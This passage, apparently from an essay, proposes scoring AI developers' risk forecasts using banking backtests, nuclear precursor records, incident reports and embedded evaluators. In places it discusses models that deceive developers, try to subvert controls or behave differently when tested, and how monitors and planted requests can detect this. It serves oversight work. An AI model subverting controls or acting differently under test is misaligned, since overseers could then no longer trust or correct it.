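Suppose a company breaches its 99% limit once in ten years. The top of the fraction is 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.0387 and the bottom is 0.01 × 0.99⁹ = 0.0091, so LR is 2 ln(4.24), or about 2.9. The test doesn't reject the limit, even though the company breached it ten times as often as promised. Two breaches would raise LR to 8.6, and the test would reject the limit. But if the true breach rate were 5% a year, five times the promised rate, only 9% of decades would contain two or more breaches.

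The 3.84 cut-off comes from an approximation for large samples. In *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, the economist Lopez simulated 250 days of trading and found that the cut-off should be about 5.0. *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting* (2026) shows that the usual approximation also fails for the standard regulatory test when the expected number of breaches stays small. At 1% a year, the expected number over ten years is 0.1. An exact calculation gives the same result here, since an accurate limit would have at least one breach in 9.6% of decades.

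Even banks, which get results every day, can't reliably detect errors in their risk estimates. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) considers a bank that exceeds its 99% limit on 3% of days rather than the expected 1%. It reports that a year of daily data would expose the error in only 65% of cases, and two years of data in about 90%. A company with one result a year would need centuries to collect as many observations.

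Kupiec's test ignores the timing of breaches. Four breaches in 250 days would pass, even on consecutive days. Campbell explains that breaches of an accurate limit should not help predict further breaches, and that clusters suggest a model is reacting too slowly to changing conditions. A developer's risk estimates may have the same problem if incidents always cluster after a new model's release, even if the annual total matches the forecast.

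### Pooling companies

Results from many companies accumulate faster. If 100 companies each have a 99% annual limit, meaning a 1% chance of a breach each year, ten years provide 1,000 results and about ten expected breaches. If the true breach rate were 3%, the expected number would be 30, and Kupiec's test would almost certainly detect the error.

This assumes that the companies' losses are independent. If breaches at any two companies in the same year have a correlation of ρ, n companies provide only as much information about the breach rate as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 100 companies and a correlation of 0.05, that is about 17 companies, so the 1,000 results carry only as much information as 168 independent ones, among which 1.7 breaches would be expected. Adding more companies soon adds little information, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here.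 Grewal and Cartagena note that technology is making companies increasingly interconnected, which should raise the correlation of their cyber losses.

AI has far fewer companies whose records can be pooled. Ten developers with ten incident-free years each would support an upper limit of about 3% a year per developer, if their risks were independent and equal. But developers use similar training methods and sometimes the same testing partners, so the actual limit would be higher. Pooling could also mask one developer's underestimates if others overestimated their risks.

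### Forecasts that resolve sooner

A developer can forecast outcomes that are observed more often than catastrophes, such as the date a model reaches a benchmark score, the number of users who attempt misuse, or the share of dangerous requests that a safeguard misses. Twenty such forecasts are enough to detect severe overconfidence, but they often miss milder overconfidence. Suppose a developer gives a 90% range for each of 20 quantities and fails the test if five or more outcomes fall outside their ranges. A calibrated developer would fail 4% of the time. A developer whose ranges contain only 60% of outcomes, as overconfident experts' often do, would fail 95% of the time, but one whose ranges contain 80% would fail only 37% of the time.

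The outcomes also need to be reasonably independent, because twenty forecasts that all depend on how fast AI improves could be right or wrong together. A good score is evidence that a developer understands the quantities it forecast, but linking those quantities to a catastrophe still requires judgement.

Safeguards are easier to test because reviewers can create the cases themselves. In 2015, undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. This weakness had not shown up in the number of bombings because very few passengers carry bombs. An AI developer can similarly plant dangerous requests in its own traffic and count how many get through. If its safeguards caught all of 300 planted requests, the rule of three would support a failure rate below 1%.

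The requests should cover every route to the model. If 1% of traffic bypassed the filters and a reviewer spread 300 requests at random across all traffic, there would be a 95% chance that at least one request bypassed them. Regular tests like this could have exposed Anthropic's gap on its contractors' platforms long before eleven months had passed. They would be less informative about new methods of attack, or about models that recognise a test and behave differently.

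A company can also ask separate teams to estimate the same quantity. In a European project that Lauridsen and colleagues described in 2002, seven teams assessed the same ammonia storage plant. They largely agreed on which accidents mattered most, but their estimates of how often the accidents would happen differed greatly. A company with only one of those estimates could not have known how much it depended on the team that made it.

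### The nuclear record

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for half a century. The 1975 US reactor safety study, WASH-1400, estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. It found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. In 1978, reviewers led by the physicist Harold Lewis couldn't determine whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that their error ranges were much too narrow.

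The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began its accident precursor programme in 1979, partly in response to that review. A precursor is a lesser event that completes part of the path to a catastrophe, such as the failure of a backup pump. Analysts enter the event into the plant's risk model as something that has happened and calculate the probability that core damage would have followed. The NRC counts the event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant one if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through most of the steel in part of the reactor's lid. No accident followed, but the NRC put the probability of core damage at about six in 1,000.

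Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimate of how often cores will melt. The programme's first report, in 1982, identified 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979. It estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times the WASH-1400 figure. The nuclear industry objected that the estimate was far too high.

By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. There had been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in which five reactor cores melted. The table compares this record with the WASH-1400 estimate and with the NRC's later benchmark of one in 10,000, assuming that accidents are independent.

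| Predicted rate per reactor-year | Expected number | Chance of three or more | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.7 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 18% | 2% |

The result depends on which meltdowns are counted and how. The same tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so for a test that assumes independence, it is better to count three accidents than five meltdowns. Including partial meltdowns at early plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would make the predictions look worse. But WASH-1400 covered two American reactor designs, and Chernobyl's was very different. In the United States alone, one core has melted in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the WASH-1400 rate, the chance of at least one meltdown over that many reactor-years is about one in five.

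In 2016 the physicist Suvrat Raju compared the industry's predictions with the worldwide record and concluded that accidents had been too frequent for the predictions to be right, even allowing for variation in safety standards over time and between regions. Some of the predictions he tested for newer designs were much lower than one in 20,000. The record is therefore strong evidence against the lowest estimates but only moderate evidence against WASH-1400.

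AI developers could count precursors too. Suppose a developer claims that its models' unauthorized actions carry a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe, and finds 40 serious cases in a year that its monitoring missed. The claim is consistent with that record only if each case had, on average, at most a 1-in-40,000 chance of leading to catastrophe. A reader who thinks the chance was 1 in 1,000 would estimate the annual risk at 4%. The count is fairly reliable, with a 90% confidence interval from 30 to 52 if the cases were independent. The chance that a case leads to catastrophe is much less certain, because AI developers have nothing like a reactor model to calculate it with.

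### Incident reports

Counting precursors requires consistent incident records. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Under the EU's code of practice, the deadline for a first report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

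These rules mostly cover events in which harm has already occurred. In California, for example, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. No one was injured at Davis-Besse, so a nuclear regulator that collected only reports of injuries would not have learned about it. California's definition does include one kind of precursor, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but the developer decides whether the increase is material.

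Coverage is also uneven for models used internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, covers models it has released and "in some cases" internal ones that might get around oversight. Large developers must also give California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't read these summaries, but a state official could compare each one with later incidents. From 2027, the state will publish annual reports that combine incidents without naming companies. Outsiders will be able to check an industry-wide forecast against these reports, but not a single developer's estimate.

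A published count also needs a denominator. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts found four serious incidents, or one in 120 million. If only the 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access are relevant, the rate is one in 2.3 million, about 50 times as high. A developer that didn't specify the denominator in advance could later choose whichever made its forecast look better.

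### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can check evidence that never reaches an incident report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says six people are on the team and use company equipment and workspace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators took no payment for METR's study of research acceleration but used free computing from Anthropic.

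Anthropic removed much of the evidence from that study, so outsiders can't recalculate the published range for the speed-up now, though they can score it if better data appear later. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes them as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Transluce, a nonprofit and one of the four outside groups, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce may ask for more access and will publish which requests OpenAI declined. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although unreleased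 models caused the company's most serious incidents of 2026. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six evaluators will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the evaluators establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the evaluators can report the refusal.

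Two of the claims that Apollo Research will assess are well suited to scoring. The first is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If evaluators reviewed 30,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempts, the rule of three would put the rate below one in 10,000, or 100 attempts per million sessions. If their method recognised only half of all attempts, that limit would double. The second claim is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion. Evaluators could test this by planting examples of such reasoning. OpenAI has run one exercise with METR to stress-test its monitors and has preliminarily agreed to another.

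METR designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to recur periodically, whether or not a company has released a new model. Developers shared their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI, and METR wrote a private report for each developer and one public report. If METR answered the same questions each time, readers could compare the answers in one edition with the evidence in the next.

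A flaw that existed when a developer made its risk estimate should count against the estimate, even if the developer fixes it before the flaw is published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it can affect the estimate's score if fixed flaws are left out.

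### A risk report that outsiders could score

Developers could combine these methods in the risk reports they already publish. A report that outsiders could score would include five things:

1. **Numerical ranges.** For each claim, the developer gives a median and a 90% range, and defines the event, the period and the denominator. It also shows how the ranges combine into its estimate of catastrophic risk.
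2. **Dated predictions.** At least 20 predictions resolve before the next report, and each names the data and the person who will decide the outcome.
3. **A sealed record.** The developer deposits every figure it removes from the public version with an outside custodian and sets a date for opening the record.
4. **A revision rule.** The developer states in advance which results would change its estimate, and by how much.
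5. **A public score.** The next report lists every prediction, including those that nobody could resolve, and an outsider calculates the score.

The table shows what some of the predictions might look like, with invented figures.

| Prediction | Forecast | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted dangerous requests that get through | 0.5% to 3% | Outside evaluator |
| Serious unauthorized actions that monitoring missed | 0 to 6 | Outside evaluator |
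| Accounts banned for seeking help with biological weapons | 20 to 90 | Developer, with an audit |
| A model scores above 90% on a named hacking benchmark by June 30 | 70% | Benchmark's maintainers |

Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months. If it made 20 predictions in each, it would have 80 to 160 after two years, enough to see whether its ranges were too narrow and whether its errors tended to go in one direction.

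The sealed record is for figures that are sensitive now but won't be in a year or two. Readers could eventually score figures such as the private estimate of Anthropic's research speed-up that Brinsa described. To prove that the record hadn't changed, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that would almost certainly differ if anyone altered it. The file should include a long random string, because otherwise an outsider could guess a short entry such as "1.9" by hashing every likely value. A hash can't show that the figures were honest. The developer could also seal several versions and later open the most flattering one, so the custodian should accept only one record for each report.

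Bank regulators already use a revision rule. Under the system Lopez describes, a bank that breached its limit no more than four times in 250 days has to hold capital of at least three times its average value-at-risk. The multiple rises with five to nine breaches and reaches four at ten, when the bank also has to improve its risk management. An AI developer could adopt a rule that if more than 3% of planted requests get through, it will double its estimate of the harm that escapes its safeguards and delay its next release until it has repeated the test.

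The rule should also require the developer to update its estimate for the old model when it publishes one for the new model. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a difference between the two estimates is a correction or a change in the risk. Anthropic updated its estimate for the old model in August for known biological weapons.

### How a developer could game the score

The easiest way for a developer to get a good score is to predict things that are almost certain. An outside evaluator could prevent this by choosing half of the questions and comparing the developer's score with the score from a simple rule, such as predicting that every quantity will stay the same.

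A developer could also give ranges so wide that they never miss. The interval score, for which lower is better, discourages this. For a 90% range, the score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. A forecast of 10 to 30 incidents scores 20 if the outcome is in the range and 120 if there are 35 incidents, while a forecast of 0 to 100 scores 100 in either case. A cautious forecaster may still prefer a fairly wide range, but the width is added to the score whether or not the outcome falls inside.

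Stopping a developer from influencing the outcome is harder. If it predicts at most six missed incidents, it can meet the forecast by ending its search after the sixth. The developer should commit to a minimum search, such as reviewing a set number of transcripts that an outsider selects, and report what share of planted incidents the search found. If the search found half of the planted incidents and six real ones, the best estimate of the true number would be about twelve.

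None of these measures directly penalises a developer for understating the probability of catastrophe. A developer could forecast benchmark scores and banned accounts honestly, then publish a catastrophe estimate that is a hundred times too low. If the estimate had to follow from the ranges, the developer would have to understate at least one factor to make it that low. Outcomes would reveal the error if that factor was a safeguard's failure rate, but not if it was the chance that a successful attack would kill a million people. Reviewers should spend most of their time on factors that can't be checked against outcomes, because scoring won't correct errors in them.

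### When prevention hides the danger

A warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. Programmers spent years fixing software that might have failed on January 1, 2000, and few serious failures followed. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated. This effect, often called the prevention paradox, is a problem for any scoring system. If developers lose credibility whenever they warn of a harm and then prevent it, they have a reason not to warn.

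A developer can reduce the problem by making separate forecasts with and without a safeguard. Suppose it estimates that the annual chance of a mass-casualty attack is 1% without a new filter and 0.1% with it, then installs the filter. A year without an attack is consistent with both estimates, and nobody can observe the same year without the filter. But the developer can also forecast that 50 to 200 users will seek help with such an attack, and that the filter will stop at least 95% of planted requests. If it then records 120 such users and the filter passes its test, the evidence supports these two forecasts, even though no attack took place.

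With the same forecasts on record, a developer can't use prevention as an excuse for a wrong estimate. If it expected 50 to 200 attempts but found two, and its monitoring caught nine attempts in ten during tests, it can't credit the filter with blocking hundreds of attackers. It might argue that the filter discouraged people from trying. Comparing the number of attempts before and after the developer announced the filter would help to test that, though a drop could also mean that attackers had moved to another model.

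The nuclear precursor programme faced this problem on a large scale. Since Three Mile Island, American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. Even the lowest rate in the programme's 1982 report implies about seven over that time. Either the estimate was too high or plants became safer after the accident, when the NRC required better training, instruments and emergency procedures. The absence of meltdowns is consistent with both explanations, but the precursors offer some evidence that plants became safer. There were several significant precursors in the 1970s, including a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. The NRC found none in the two decades after Davis-Besse, which suggests that improvements at the plants account for at least part of the difference.
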